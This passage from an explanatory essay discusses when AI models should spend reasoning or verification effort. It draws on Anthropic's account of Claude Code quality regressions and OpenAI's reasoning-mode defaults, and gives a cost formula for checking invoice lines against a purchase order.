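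Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that a good rebuttal takes space because the model has to point out the false premise, explain the error and supply the right information. This is plausible, though some rebuttals can be as brief as "That never happened". Another possible reason is that a word limit also restricts how much reasoning a model can do if it has no separate reasoning stage. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Under either one, asking for the full table of invoice lines followed by a short summary is safer than asking for a short answer from the start.

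In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced weeks of customer complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes, all meant to reduce delay or output.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced "slightly lower intelligence" and much less delay on most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

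On March 26 Anthropic introduced a feature to speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The feature was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it at every later turn. As the session continued, Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, which made it forgetful and repetitive.

On April 16, Anthropic instructed the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had found no harm. A wider set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

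These figures measure coding quality in general, and the account doesn't include an estimate of how much of the loss came from skipped checks. It does show that a small average loss in a developer's tests can be noticeable in use, perhaps because good results on easy tasks offset worse results on difficult ones. It also shows that a default setting matters more than an optional one, because few people change the default.

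With Opus 4.6, Anthropic had also introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much reasoning a task needs (Fortune, 2026). This avoids using the same amount of reasoning on every request, but it depends on the model recognising which requests need care, and Mirzaei's smallest model failed badly at a similar decision.

OpenAI has tried both automatic and manual control over when ChatGPT uses reasoning. GPT-5 launched in 2025 with a router that sent some questions to a fast model and others to a reasoning model. According to The Decoder, some users found the router opaque and unreliable, and OpenAI added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model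 to Cut Back on Costs*.

The arrangement continues with the GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that users on those two plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and have to select "Think" for harder questions. Most subscribers to the more expensive plans set a thinking level themselves, and business customers can still let ChatGPT add thinking automatically.

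Manual control suits people who know when they need it. Someone who uploads an invoice to a free account and asks whether it is correct gets the fast answer unless they select "Think". They may not realise that the question is hard, because it takes only a few words to ask.

### A rule for deciding when to check

The formula at the start of this section counts every wrong answer equally and treats time as free. A practical rule has to include what errors and delays cost. Let $E$ be the amount saved by catching an error, $r$ the chance that the check objects to a right answer, $F$ the cost of each such false alarm, and $D$ the cost of the delay and computing. With $f$ now standing for the chance of catching an error that is there, a check is worth making if

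$$(1-a)\,f\,E \;>\; a\,r\,F + D$$

If the system accepts every change the check proposes, a false alarm becomes a wrong answer, so the loss from a false alarm, $F$, is about as large as $E$. If a person reviews each objection first, $F$ is only a few minutes of their time.

Take a casual question, such as the year a film came out. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and a wrong answer would waste a minute of the user's time. Even a perfect check, with no false alarms, would save an average of

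$$0.05 \times 60 = 3 \text{ seconds}$$

A ten-second check of the date isn't worth the wait, but it would be if the user were about to print the date in a book.

For the 60-line invoice, suppose again that the model judges 99% of lines correctly, and that a comparison with the purchase order catches nine errors in ten. Suppose also that it wrongly objects to one correct verdict in a hundred, that a clerk needs £1 worth of time to deal with each false alarm, and that the check costs £2 in delay and computing. On an average invoice, it catches

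$$60 \times 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.54$$

errors and raises about 0.59 false alarms. The total cost is about £2.59, so the check pays if catching an error saves more than

$$\frac{£2.59}{0.54} \approx £4.80$$

Two units that the company never ordered will usually cost more than that.

Asking the model to "double-check" without sending it back to the purchase order is much less worthwhile. If it fixed 5% of errors and spoiled 1.2% of correct verdicts, roughly as Qwen3-4B did on finished school problems, then for about every 33 invoices it would catch one error and raise about 24 false alarms. If the changed verdicts went into the reports without review, the reports would end up with more errors than before. Those rates come from a small model and a different task, so they are only a rough guide.

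The checks that take the least effort should come first. A program can do the multiplication and count the rows with very little computation. The model can then compare the lines with the order, and the clerk can look at mismatches and unchecked rows.

The company can use the same rule to decide when to stop checking. After one good comparison, each invoice still has an average of 0.06 errors. A second comparison at the same cost would catch at most 0.054 of them, so it would pay for itself only if catching an error saved at least about £48. The real threshold is probably higher, because the second comparison tends to miss the same errors as the first.
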